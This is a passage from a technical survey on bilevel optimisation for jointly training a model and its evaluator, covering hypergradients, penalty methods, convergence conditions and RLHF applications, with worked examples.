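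Short-horizon bias and the error in the running example both come from optimising against a follower that has not finished reacting. Wu and colleagues proved that the bias disappears from their quadratic problem if there is no noise, or if the curvature and noise are the same in every direction. The running example has neither noise nor uneven curvature, but its leader still stops in the wrong place because it chooses the follower's target, not just how fast the follower moves.

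In both cases, truncation does no harm if the follower stops after K steps. For example, a leader that unrolls five steps computes its influence exactly if the follower always restarts from zero and trains for five steps. Wu and colleagues make the same exception for few-shot learning, where a model adapts to a new task in a few steps. In most solver–evaluator training, however, the follower keeps its parameters between rounds, so its reaction accumulates over many rounds.

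### Replacing second derivatives with a penalty

Penalty methods need neither a Hessian nor a record of the follower's training. They let the leader choose both x and y but charge it whenever y is not the follower's best response:

minimise f(x, y) + λ(g(x, y) − min g) over x and y.

Here min g is the lowest loss the follower could reach for the same x, and λ is a positive number that sets the size of the charge. Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, turned this into an algorithm that uses only first derivatives. It trains two copies of the follower. The first copy lowers g alone and so approaches the best response y*. The second lowers f + λg and settles slightly to one side of y*, at a point y_λ that is better for the leader. The leader then follows the gradient

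∇x f(x, y_λ) + λ[∇x g(x, y_λ) − ∇x g(x, y*)].

The bracket compares the same first derivative at two nearby points, which is a standard way to estimate a second derivative without computing one.

In the running example min g is zero, so the leader minimises ½(x − 2)² + ½y² + ½λ(y − x)². For a given x, the best y is λx/(1 + λ), which falls short of the follower's best response by x/(1 + λ). Substituting it in gives a leader's slope of (x − 2) + λx/(1 + λ), which is zero at

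x = 2(1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ).

The leader stops at 1.33 when λ = 1, at 1.05 when λ = 10, and at 1.005 when λ = 100. Its slope differs from the true hypergradient by x/(1 + λ). Kwon and colleagues prove that, for any strongly convex follower with suitably smooth losses, this error is at most a constant divided by λ.

No finite penalty weight λ removes the error completely. The follower's loss is almost flat near its best response, so a small departure of size d adds a penalty of only about ½λd², while it reduces the leader's own loss by an amount proportional to d. When d is small enough, the reduction is larger than the penalty, so some departure always lowers the leader's total loss.

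A very large λ makes training slow. In the running example, the penalised loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 1 + 2λ in another. With λ = 100, gradient descent diverges unless the learning rate is below about 0.01, and at that rate it makes slow progress along the flatter direction. Kwon and colleagues therefore start with a small λ and raise it gradually. Their method outperformed existing methods that use second derivatives in a test on images of handwritten digits with partly corrupted labels, where the leader learns how much weight to give each training example.

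The choice of penalty also matters. The follower's squared slope is zero at its best response, but penalising it can leave gradient descent stuck elsewhere. *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* (Shen, Xiao and Chen, 2023) gives an example. The leader minimises sin²(y − 2π/3), but y must minimise the follower's loss, y² + 2 sin² y. The only minimum of that loss is at y = 0, so 0 is the solution. With the squared-slope penalty, gradient descent can get stuck at y = 2π/3 ≈ 2.09, however large the penalty. The follower's slope there is about 2.46, but its curvature is zero, so small changes in y barely alter the slope. Penalising the follower's excess loss with weight λ avoids this problem, because the penalty's gradient at that point is about 2.46λ and a large enough λ pushes y away.

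Shen and colleagues also prove that the excess-loss penalty recovers approximate solutions for some followers whose loss is not strongly convex and whose Hessian may therefore not be invertible.

### An actor that anticipates its critic

Prakash and colleagues tested whether a better hypergradient helps a real solver and evaluator. Their algorithm, Bilevel Policy Optimization (BLPO), makes the actor the leader and the critic the follower. The critic takes several gradient steps for each actor step, and the actor follows a hypergradient computed with the Nyström method.

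BLPO provably gets close to a stationary point of the actor's hyper-objective in polynomial time, with high probability. Over K actor steps, the average squared norm of the hypergradient is at most a term proportional to 1/K plus a fixed error from the Nyström approximation. A stationary point satisfies the necessary conditions for a local Stackelberg equilibrium but may not be one.

The proof assumes a linear critic, which predicts future reward as a weighted sum of fixed features of the situation. The critic's squared error is then strongly convex in the weights if no feature is redundant. The critics in the experiments were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the theorem does not cover them.

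The theorem also requires the Nyström approximation to sample many columns of the Hessian. For a Hessian with p columns and a target accuracy ε, the number sampled must grow in proportion to p/ε⁴. Unless the constant of proportionality is tiny, this exceeds p for any small ε, which would remove the saving that motivates the method. Far fewer columns may be enough in practice. The researchers used between one and eight when they measured the method's accuracy on 100 small networks.

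Prakash and colleagues compared BLPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard actor–critic algorithm without a reaction term, on eight simulated control tasks with 15 random seeds each. BLPO learned significantly better policies on the walking task Walker2d and the hopping task Hopper, and needed less experience on two pendulum-balancing tasks. It roughly matched PPO on the rest. They argue that anticipation helps most when a change in the actor greatly alters the values the critic must learn. On the easier tasks, PPO already finds near-optimal policies.

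The researchers report that BLPO's gains required both the Nyström method for computing the hypergradient and the critic's extra steps. A version that used conjugate gradients instead never scored better than the Nyström version and ran more slowly on every task. BLPO took longer to run than PPO on the simple tasks, but the gap narrowed when the simulator took up most of the running time. The researchers recommend BLPO when experience is hard to collect.

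BLPO's hypergradient is a rough approximation. The algorithm caps the size of the solution v to prevent huge steps, and it reuses the same recorded experience in two places where an unbiased estimate would need fresh samples. It also uses damping of 50, which Prakash and colleagues note is mild compared with earlier work that used conjugate gradients. Zheng and colleagues used 500 for actor–critic training, and Fiez and colleagues used 10,000 for a generator and discriminator. But in a direction with curvature 1, damping of 50 removes 98% of the reaction. In the running example, it would leave the leader at 1.96, almost where a myopic leader stops. Only directions with curvature well above 50 keep most of their reaction, so the experiments test a partial correction.

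### What language-model training uses

Most systems that train a language model together with its evaluator omit the hypergradient. *EvoLM*, *RL Tango* and *Cooper* update each part with its ordinary training signal. The small-scale tests by Gauthier and colleagues are an exception because they include an approximate reaction term.

The exact term is especially hard to compute in reinforcement learning. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that the second derivatives of a policy's expected reward require either a model of the environment or very resource-intensive estimates from samples. They therefore use a penalty method, with the reward as leader and the policy as follower. In an RLHF experiment training a small language model to write happy tweets, their algorithm converged to a substantially better solution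 than comparable methods.

Liao and colleagues are more doubtful about penalty methods at scale, because the extra variables and constraints can make them less competitive when training uses large models and noisy gradients. The two positions are compatible if the better method depends on the type of follower. A reward model fitted to a fixed batch of comparisons has an ordinary supervised loss, whose Hessian–vector products take little compute, so implicit differentiation is practical. A policy that learns by trial and error has no such loss, which makes implicit differentiation harder, and a penalty avoids that difficulty. Implicit differentiation may therefore suit algorithms in which the policy leads, while a penalty may suit those in which the reward model leads.

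Researchers also use bilevel methods to choose training data. The leader selects or weights examples, and the follower is the model trained on them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) starts from a random selection, estimates how adding a little more of each example would change the loss on a target task, then adjusts the selection and repeats. For language models, *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) cites ScaleBiO, which reweights training data, and SEAL, which selects data for safer fine-tuning. In these applications the follower is a language model, but the leader is a set of data weights rather than an evaluator that scores the model's answers.

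## What is guaranteed when the evaluator leads and the solver adapts?

If the follower's loss is strongly convex and both losses are smooth, a standard theorem guarantees that a leader using gradient descent with an estimated hypergradient reaches a point where the hypergradient is close to zero. But when the evaluator leads, the follower is a policy, and a policy's training objective is not strongly convex. Researchers studying this case therefore look for a weaker condition and modify the policy's objective to meet it.

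### The standard theorem

A loss is smooth if its derivatives change at a limited rate. The theorem assumes this for first and second derivatives, and also limits how steeply the leader's loss depends on the follower's parameters. Strong convexity keeps the inverse Hessian bounded. Together, these conditions limit how fast each part of the hypergradient formula changes with x, so the slope of the hyper-objective F changes by at most some constant M per unit of x.

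The rest of the proof is ordinary gradient descent with an error. Suppose the leader's estimate of the hypergradient is off by e and its learning rate α is at most 1/M. Each step then satisfies

F(new x) ≤ F(x) − (α/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (α/2)‖e‖²,

so F falls whenever the error is smaller than the true slope. F cannot go below its minimum, F_min, so adding up T steps gives

average ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2(F(start) − F_min)/(αT) + average ‖e‖².

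The part that depends on the starting point shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The other part is an error that depends on how far the follower has trained. If the follower's objective is strongly convex, a few extra steps per round reduce this error quickly, as the bound of Grazzi and colleagues shows. Ghadimi and Wang's *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming* (2018) gives a guarantee of this kind, and Chakraborty and colleagues based their algorithm for reward models on it.

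Training takes more computation when gradients are estimated from random samples. Researchers usually measure this by the number of samples needed to bring the squared size of the hypergradient down to a target ε. In a comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the basic first-order method of Kwon and colleagues needs Õ(ε^−3.5) samples under strong convexity, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Making the target ten times smaller therefore takes about 3,200 times as many samples. A later method by Yang, Xiao and Ji (2023), which averages gradients over time, needs O(ε^−1.5) samples, so the same change takes about 32 times as many.

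None of these results guarantees a global minimum, or even a local one. Suppose the follower is the one from the running example, whose best response is y = x, and the leader's cost is y⁴/4 + y³/3 − y². The hyper-objective is then x⁴/4 + x³/3 − x², and its slope is x(x − 1)(x + 2). The global minimum is at x = −2, where the cost is −2.67. But a leader that starts anywhere above 0 and takes small steps ends at x = 1, a local minimum with a cost of −0.42. A leader that starts at exactly 0 never moves because the slope is zero, even though 0 is a local maximum. The follower's problem is strongly convex, but that does not make the leader's hyper-objective convex.

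The theorem also bounds an average over all steps, so at least one step must have a small hypergradient. That step may not be the last one, which usually produces the model a developer keeps.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The usual replacement for strong convexity is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. A loss g meets it if, for some fixed μ > 0 and every y,

½‖∇g(y)‖² ≥ μ(g(y) − min g).

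This condition means that the slope must be steep wherever the loss is high. Every stationary point is then a global minimum, and gradient descent still shrinks the excess loss by a fixed factor at each step. Every strongly convex loss meets the condition, and so do some nonconvex losses. One is y² + 2 sin² y, the follower's loss in the earlier penalty example, which meets it with μ = ½ even though its curvature at y = π/2 is −2.

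The PL condition alone does not guarantee that the follower has a unique best response. For example, the loss (y₁ + y₂ − x)² satisfies the condition, but every point on the line y₁ + y₂ = x minimizes it. Hypergradient theorems that assume PL therefore usually assume a unique best response as well.

Zeng and colleagues credit Chen, Xu and Zhang (2024) with a rate of Õ(ε^−3) under the PL condition. This is better than the basic method's rate under strong convexity, even though PL is a weaker assumption. These rates are upper bounds on what particular algorithms need, so they can't be used to rank the problems by difficulty.

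Researchers disagree about whether policies meet the PL condition. Chakraborty and colleagues assume they do, arguing that a policy's expected reward satisfies PL under common policy parameterisations. Zeng and colleagues say the condition generally fails. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, point out that μ can vary from policy to policy in the known results, while the bilevel proofs require one value for all policies.

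A policy with one decision, two actions and a single parameter θ shows the difficulty. The actions earn rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy chooses the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Its expected reward is p, the slope in θ is p(1 − p), and the shortfall from the best reward is 1 − p. PL therefore requires μ to be at most ½p²(1 − p). This limit is 0.06 at p = 0.5 but only 0.00005 at p = 0.01, because a policy that almost never tries the better action gets almost no signal to try it more. The limit also goes to zero as p approaches 1. A single μ works if p stays within a range such as 0.1 to 0.9, but training moves p out of that range toward the best policy, p = 1.

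### A reward model that accounts for its own data

When a reward model leads, its error L(θ*(φ), φ) is averaged over outputs of the policy trained on its rewards. Changing the reward model's parameters φ therefore also changes which outputs it scores.

Write ℓ(o, φ) for the reward model's error on output o and π(o) for the probability that the optimal policy produces o. Differentiating the average gives

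dL/dφ = average of ∇φ ℓ(o, φ) + average of ℓ(o, φ) · ∇φ log π(o).

The term with ∇φ ℓ is the ordinary reward-model gradient, which improves accuracy on the current outputs. The term with ∇φ log π steers the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Suppose the policy produces two kinds of output equally often, and the reward model's error is 0.2 on the first and 0.6 on the second, so the average error is 0.4. If a change in the reward makes the policy produce the first kind 60% of the time, the average error falls to 0.36, even though the error on each kind is unchanged.

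Ordinary RLHF does not account for how changing the reward model changes the policy. *PARL* (Chakraborty et al.) does. The policy takes K gradient steps under the current reward, and the reward update then uses implicit differentiation to estimate how the policy would respond to a change in the reward parameters φ. Over T reward updates, the average squared norm of the hypergradient (the gradient of the reward model's objective, including the policy's response) is at most a constant divided by T.

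This O(1/T) rate matches the standard theorem's, but T counts reward updates, each of which can require many policy steps. The analysis lets the number of policy steps grow from one update to the next so that the total error stays bounded. With t policy steps before update t, for example, T updates take about T²/2 policy steps. The proof assumes exact gradients and second derivatives, whereas a real system has to estimate them from samples. It also assumes that the policy's objective satisfies the PL condition, has a unique optimum, and has a Hessian with no eigenvalues near zero.

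Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. A program picked one clip from each pair using the true reward, with occasional mistakes to imitate human judges. Averaged over five runs, the algorithm earned more true reward than PEBBLE, an earlier method that lacks the steering part, and needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task. After half a million steps in the door task, its policy opened the door while PEBBLE's got stuck. The result is encouraging, but these policies act in continuous spaces, where nobody has shown that the theorem's assumptions hold.

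### How entropy gives the policy one best response

Adding a bonus for randomness is a common way to make a policy's optimisation problem better behaved. The policy then maximises its expected reward plus β times its entropy, where β is a positive weight and entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. For a single decision with rewards r(a), the best policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to e^(r(a)/β).

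With two actions, let d be the first action's reward minus the second's. Without the bonus, the best response is to always choose the first action if d is positive and never choose it if d is negative. If d is zero, every policy is equally good. With the bonus, the best response for any d is to choose the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/β)), which is ½ when the rewards tie. When d = 0.1, p is 0.52 for β = 1, 0.73 for β = 0.1 and 0.99995 for β = 0.01.

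The best response now changes smoothly with the reward, so the evaluator can differentiate it. Its steepest slope is 1/(4β), so the response becomes more abrupt as β shrinks. A large β makes the evaluator's problem easier, but the solver then often takes the worse action.

Shen and colleagues prove that the best policy is still unique when it makes many decisions, if the regulariser is entropy or another strongly convex function and there are finitely many states and actions. A state is the situation in which the policy chooses an action.

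In one simple setting, the evaluator's problem has an exact global solution. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) chooses a reward so that a model trained on it, with an entropy bonus, fits a dataset as well as possible. In one dimension, the reward is −u times the squared distance between the model's output and the true value, and the evaluator chooses u. The model's best response is to centre its outputs on the mean of the data, with variance β/(2u). If the data's variance is 4 and β is 1, the evaluator should choose u = 1/8 so that the two variances match. Doubling u would halve the model's variance and make the model overconfident. Without the entropy bonus, the variance would collapse to zero for every u, so the evaluator's choice would have no effect. The solution is exact because the data and the model are Gaussian with linear means.

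### Penalties instead of second derivatives

The Hessian can be hard to estimate even when the best response is unique, so Shen and colleagues use penalties. Their value penalty applies the earlier excess-loss penalty to the policy's shortfall in reward. Their Bellman penalty penalises choosing actions with low long-run value. To keep the relevant shortfall below δ, the penalty weight λ must grow like 1/δ for the value penalty but only like 1/√δ for the Bellman penalty. The algorithm then needs Õ(λ/ε) updates to reach a near-stationary point of the penalised problem.

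In ten random games with 100 states and five actions each for the leader and the follower, the follower found its best response under every method, and the leader earned more with either penalty than with myopic updates. The penalty-based method was also tested on Atari games against the original RLHF algorithm of Christiano and colleagues, using preferences simulated from the game score. It earned higher scores on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man and came close to a policy trained on the true score. On Seaquest the two methods reached similar final scores, but the original was less stable.

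### Learning in a single loop

The algorithm of Shen and colleagues uses a nested loop to re-solve the policy's problem before each leader update. Zeng and colleagues remove the inner loop by updating everything at once, with smaller steps for the reward than for the policies.

Like the method of Kwon and colleagues, their algorithm trains two copies of the follower, here an ordinary policy and one shifted towards the leader's objective. The penalty part of the reward update raises the reward for what the shifted policy does and lowers it for what the ordinary policy does. This rewards the ordinary policy for moving towards behaviour that serves the leader's objective. Each update needs one new sample from each policy.

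With a fixed entropy weight, the algorithm needs Õ(ε^−3) samples to approach a stationary point of the regularised problem. Zeng and colleagues also let the weight fade to zero, which recovers the original problem without entropy. As the weight fades, the best policy approaches the most random of the policies that are optimal without entropy. The number of samples needed rises to Õ(ε^−10), because the problem becomes less well behaved as training goes on. In the theorem's schedule, the entropy weight after k updates is proportional to k^(−1/20), so it takes about a million updates to halve and 10²⁰ to fall to a tenth.

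Zeng and colleagues compare their rates with those from three other studies of the regularised problem: *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma and colleagues, 2024), *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025), and *On the Sample Complexity Bounds in Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table below ignores logarithmic factors.

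| Work | Policy's problem | Loop | Guarantee | Cost of a target ε ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Regularised | Nested | Õ(λ/ε) updates | 10 times the updates, if λ stays fixed |
| Thoma and colleagues | Regularised | Nested | Õ(ε^−4) samples | 10,000 times the samples |
| Yang, Gao and Yuan | Regularised | Nested | Õ(ε^−3.5) samples | About 3,200 times the samples |
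| Gaur and colleagues | Regularised | Nested | Õ(ε^−3) samples | 1,000 times the samples |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy weight | Regularised | Single | Õ(ε^−3) samples | 1,000 times the samples |
| Zeng and colleagues, fading entropy weight | Original | Single | Õ(ε^−10) samples | 10 billion times the samples |

A nested method has to set its target accuracy in advance, because the target determines how long each inner loop runs. The single-loop guarantee holds wherever training stops.

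The result for the original problem depends on a doubtful assumption by Zeng and colleagues that the Hessian of the policy's objective is invertible for every policy and every entropy weight, including zero. In the two-action example without entropy, the second derivative in θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = ½ and tends to zero as the policy approaches the optimum. The hypergradient formula needs an invertible Hessian only at the best response. A positive entropy weight makes the Hessian invertible there, but a weight of zero does not.

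The example also shows that a stationary point of the original problem may be a poor outcome for the leader. Without entropy, the best response changes only by jumping where the two actions tie. The reaction term is therefore zero wherever it exists, so a point can count as stationary just because the myopic gradient is zero, even if a slightly larger change in the reward would switch the policy to behaviour that the leader much prefers.

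In the first experiment, the leader places a goal on a 10 × 10 grid and the policy learns to walk to it. The leader's objective rewards placing the goal near the centre, but also rewards a policy that favours moving down and right. Zeng and colleagues gave the second term enough weight to make the bottom-right corner the best place for the goal. Their algorithm found this global optimum, which the theorem does not guarantee. A myopic leader did worse because its gradient includes only the reward for being near the centre. Two versions with fixed entropy weights, one large and one small, also did worse than the version with a decreasing weight.

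The second experiment, the tweet-writing test, uses four-layer transformers for both the reward model and the language model. A rule-based program scored each text's sentiment from −1 to 1 and preferred the higher-scoring text in each pair. The algorithm outperformed methods including myopic alternating updates and standard RLHF with a reward model trained once and then frozen. But the entropy weight was zero throughout, a setting that neither theorem covers.

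### A critic that writes feedback

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) applies the leader–follower idea to an evaluator that writes text. In its method, Bi-NAC, an actor model attempts a problem, a critic model comments on the attempt, and the actor tries again. An automatic checker scores the second answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The critic, which is the evaluator, leads at the upper level, and the actor follows at the lower level.

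The feedback is meant to help when correct answers are rare. The standard baseline, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. With a one-billion-parameter model and four answers per programming problem, 74% of groups gave no training signal.

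The main comparison uses MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), MBPP (short Python tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Scores are percentages of correct answers. The size of a Bi-NAC system includes both the actor and the critic.

| System | MATH-500 | MBPP | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3 billion parameters | 41.4 | 61.6 | 36.4 |
| Bi-NAC, 2 billion | 46.6 | 66.7 | 41.2 |
| GRPO, 7 billion | 48.4 | 72.2 | 43.6 |
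| Bi-NAC, 6 billion | 51.4 | 75.0 | 49.3 |

Part of the advantage may come from the second attempt, which the single-actor GRPO systems do not get. A separate set of tests on MATH-500 is more informative because every system answers twice. With a trained actor and fixed, generic feedback, accuracy was 39.6%. Training the critic as well raised it to 41.8%, and adding the bilevel term raised it to 46.6%. The evidence for the bilevel term is moderate, because that last gain is 24 problems out of 500 and each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

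It is less clear that the gain comes from solving a bilevel problem. In Bi-NAC the actor and the critic have the same objective, the probability that the second answer is correct. Choosing the best critic for a best-responding actor is then an ordinary joint maximisation over the pair. The reaction term also vanishes once the actor has fully adapted, for the same reason as in a zero-sum game.

In theory, the bilevel term compares the current actor with a fully adapted one. Computing the fully adapted actor would take too long, so Singh and colleagues substitute a recent checkpoint, a saved earlier copy of the actor. If the actor is improving, this copy is usually worse than the current one. In practice, the term therefore gives the critic extra credit for feedback that helps the current actor and reduces that credit if the feedback also helped the older copy. This may be a useful training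 signal, but it does not approximate the best response in the formula. Singh and colleagues give no convergence theorem for the method.

### From finite tables to language models

The theorems for entropy-regularised policies cover finite problems, and the clearest cases use a tabular policy, which stores a separate number for every action in every state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. No table could hold them all, so a language model uses a neural network, which shares its parameters across all texts. A change that improves one response can therefore worsen another.

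The constants in the theorems also become useless at this scale. Zeng and colleagues require training to have some chance of starting in every state. The PL constant they cite for tabular policies shrinks with the square of the smallest starting probability and the square of the smallest probability the policy gives any action. Among 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 0.00002, and its square is at most 4 × 10^−10. The chance of starting from a particular half-written text is smaller still, and in ordinary RLHF it is usually zero, because training starts from prompts. The theorem's bound on the number of samples would then be too large to be useful for a real training run.

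Shen and colleagues describe a special case that is closer to practice, in which each complete answer counts as one action and a penalty for moving away from a reference model replaces the entropy bonus. The solver's best response then multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the reward model's problem gives almost the same objective as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. This approach needs no inner loop and does not rely on PL.

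The formula still assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over answers, which a neural network can only approximate. The bilevel objective averages over answers from the current policy, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so DPO has no counterpart to the steering part of the gradient in *PARL*.

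## What goes wrong when the follower has no single best response?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the follower has one best response to each choice the leader makes. A neural network usually has many. Its hidden units can swap places without changing its output, so a single layer of 64 units, like those in BLPO's critic, has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings. These ties don't affect the leader, whose objective depends only on the network's output. Ties that do affect the leader arise when a network has more parameters than training examples, because infinitely many settings then typically fit the data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. For example, two reward models might both fit every human comparison but give very different scores to a new kind of answer. If the policy leads, its best choice depends on which of the two will score its answers.

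### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

Write S(x) for the set of all the follower's best responses to x. The classical literature turns this set into a hyper-objective in two ways:

optimistic: F(x) = the lowest f(x, y) over all y in S(x),

pessimistic: F(x) = the highest f(x, y) over all y in S(x).

In Garrido-Merchán's commitment game, the fair coin toss earns the leader 3.5 if the indifferent follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, and 1.5 if it doesn't. A pessimistic leader should therefore play its first action slightly less than half the time. At 49%, the follower strictly prefers the action that suits the leader, and the leader earns 3.49. At 49.9% it earns 3.499, but at exactly 50% its worst case drops to 1.5. The pessimistic problem has no best choice, because from any point just below 50% the leader can get closer to 3.5 by moving closer to 50%.

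Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, doubt that either reading fits machine learning. Both have the follower break ties according to the leader's objective, which the follower often can't access. For example, when a developer tunes settings on validation data, the network trains only on training data. Likewise, fitting a reward model to human comparisons does nothing to favour or penalise the policy on answers the comparisons don't cover.

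### A hyper-objective with a jump

A small example, which Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, credit to a 1987 paper by Lucchetti and colleagues, shows what ties do to the leader's problem:

f(x, y) = x² + y² for the leader,

g(x, y) = xy for the follower, with y between 0 and 1.

We can think of y as the probability that a policy takes one of two actions, and x as the extra cost of that action. If x is positive, the follower chooses y = 0 and the leader's cost is x². If x is negative, the follower chooses y = 1 and the leader's cost is x² + 1. At x = 0, every y is equally good for the follower.

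As x approaches 0, the hyper-objective tends to 0 from the right and to 1 from the left. It has a nonzero slope of 2x away from x = 0, and the jump leaves it with no slope at x = 0. It therefore has no stationary point, even though x = 0 is the global minimum under the optimistic reading.

Gradient descent can still appear to converge. Starting from x = −1 with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8, so x approaches 0 but never crosses it. After 30 steps the slope is about −0.002 and the leader's loss is still 1. An algorithm that stops when the slope is small would stop here, although a tiny positive x would bring the loss close to 0.

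The jump in F comes from a jump in S(x), which is {1} for negative x, the whole interval at x = 0, and {0} for positive x. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, when S(x) is always non-empty, closed and bounded, it changes continuously with x if and only if the optimistic hyper-objective is continuous for every continuous leader cost.

One remedy is to change the follower's loss so that the follower has a single best response. In the example, adding ½βy² makes y fall steadily from 1 to 0 as x rises from −β to 0. The jump becomes a steep slope, and a leader that starts on the left and takes small enough steps reaches a cost of 0. The entropy bonus smooths a policy's response in a similar way.

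Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, combine this term with a second one that smooths any constraints and kinks in the follower's problem. Their method applies to followers whose loss is convex but not strongly convex. As both terms shrink, the points it finds approach a stationary point of the original problem, provided that the follower has a single, stable best response near the limit. A weaker version of the result requires only that all the best responses near the limit give the leader the same loss. The theorem doesn't cover the jump example, which meets neither condition at x = 0. Smoothing works there partly by luck, because the added term and the leader both favour small y.

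### When the follower's loss is almost flat

Training can still fail when the follower has a single best response, if the follower takes too long to reach it. Chen and colleagues prove this for a broad class of algorithms that keep each parameter at its starting value of zero until they compute a gradient that is nonzero for that parameter. The class includes standard forms of implicit differentiation, unrolling and the first-order penalty method.

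The proof fixes the number of leader rounds, T, and the number of follower steps per round, K, and then builds a follower with 2TK parameters in a chain. The follower's loss pulls the first parameter towards a small positive target and each later parameter towards its neighbour. All of them start at zero, so each gradient step can make only one more parameter nonzero. The leader's cost depends only on the second half of the chain, which the follower's TK steps don't reach in time to affect the leader. The leader's gradient therefore stays at zero and its variable x stays at its starting value of 0, although the true hyper-objective, ½(x + 1)², has its minimum at x = −1.

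For 10 rounds of 5 steps, the chain has 100 parameters. Its loss has a unique minimum, but its curvature ranges from about 0.00006 to about 1. More steps would solve this chain, but a longer chain would need even more. The theorem therefore shows that no fixed number of steps is enough for every convex follower, but it does not show that any one problem is impossible to solve.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) study uniform convexity, a condition between strong and ordinary convexity, in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*. It requires the follower's loss to rise above its tangent at any point by at least (μ/p)dᵖ at distance d, where μ is positive and p is at least 2. Setting p = 2 gives strong convexity, while p = 4 allows losses as flat as y⁴, whose curvature is zero at the minimum. The follower still has one best response, but the Hessian of its loss may not be invertible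 there, so the usual hypergradient formula can fail.

In one of their examples, the leader's cost is y³ and the follower's loss is ¼y⁴ − y sin x. The follower's slope is y³ − sin x, so at its best response y³ = sin x. The hyper-objective is therefore sin x, which is smooth. But the usual formula for its slope divides by the follower's curvature, 3y², which is zero at x = 0. The new theorem differentiates with respect to y³ instead of y. The follower's slope and the leader's cost both rise by 1 for each unit of y³, so the formula gives the correct slope, cos x. This works only if the leader's cost is flat in y where the follower's curvature is zero. If the leader's cost were y, the hyper-objective would be the cube root of sin x, whose slope at x = 0 is infinite.

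The guarantee requires far more samples as p grows. Making the squared hypergradient ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many samples when p = 2, but ten million times as many when p = 4. The guarantee relaxes strong convexity but still requires a single best response, so it doesn't cover a network that has many.

### How hard the problem can get

The jump example restricts y to an interval, but the leader's objective can also jump when y is unconstrained, even if both costs are smooth. Bolte and colleagues prove that almost any function can be the optimistic hyper-objective of a bilevel problem whose two costs are infinitely differentiable. The function must be lower semicontinuous, which means that it may jump but must take the lower value where it does, and the set of points where it is finite must include its own boundary.

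Convexity doesn't prevent jumps either, as reducing one of their constructions to a single inequality shows. Let the follower choose w between 0 and 1 and any number z to minimise (1 − xz)² − xw, and let the leader's cost be wzx. For positive x, the follower chooses w = 1 and z = 1/x, so the leader's cost is 1. For negative x, it chooses w = 0, so the cost is 0. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent, but the leader's cost is 0 whatever the follower does. The optimistic and pessimistic readings therefore agree everywhere, yet the hyper-objective still jumps from 0 to 1 as x becomes positive. It is also flat on both sides of the jump, so a leader that starts at a positive x has no gradient to guide it to the lower cost.

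The second theorem concerns computation time. When both costs are polynomials, deciding whether the leader can get its cost below a given level is Σ₂ᵖ-hard ("sigma-two-p hard"). The class Σ₂ᵖ extends the better-known class NP, which contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". One example is whether a school can make a timetable without clashes, where the timetable itself is the evidence.

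Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP. Each problem in this class is to decide whether there is a choice such that, for every possible reply, some easily checked condition holds. Bilevel problems have this form because a proposed pair (x, y) counts only if no other y gives the follower a lower loss, so checking one pair can mean ruling out an enormous number of alternatives. A Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Unless Σ₂ᵖ equals NP, which most experts doubt, there is no general way to check a proposed "yes" answer to such a problem quickly.

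Both theorems are worst-case results that use costs built to be difficult, so a particular solver and evaluator may still succeed. But the theorems rule out a general guarantee based only on smoothness, so any positive result needs a further assumption about the follower, such as the PL condition.

### A zero slope that is not a best response

When the follower's loss is not convex, an algorithm can also mistake some other point for a best response. Many methods replace the requirement that y minimises g with the weaker requirement that g has zero slope in y, which hilltops and saddles also satisfy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*, illustrate the danger with these costs:

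f(x, y) = (x − 2)² + y² for the leader,

g(x, y) = ¼y⁴ − ½xy² for the follower.

The leader's cost is lowest at (2, 0), where it is 0. The slope of the follower's loss in y, y³ − xy, is also zero there, so a method that checks only the slope will accept this point as the solution. But the loss has curvature −2 in y at that point, so y = 0 is a local maximum. The follower's actual best responses to x = 2 are √2 and −√2, and the leader's cost is 2 at either one.

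For any positive x, the follower's best responses are √x and −√x. This tie is harmless because the leader's cost is the same for both. The hyper-objective is (x − 2)² + x, and its slope is 2x − 3, so the true optimum is at x = 1.5, with a cost of 1.75.

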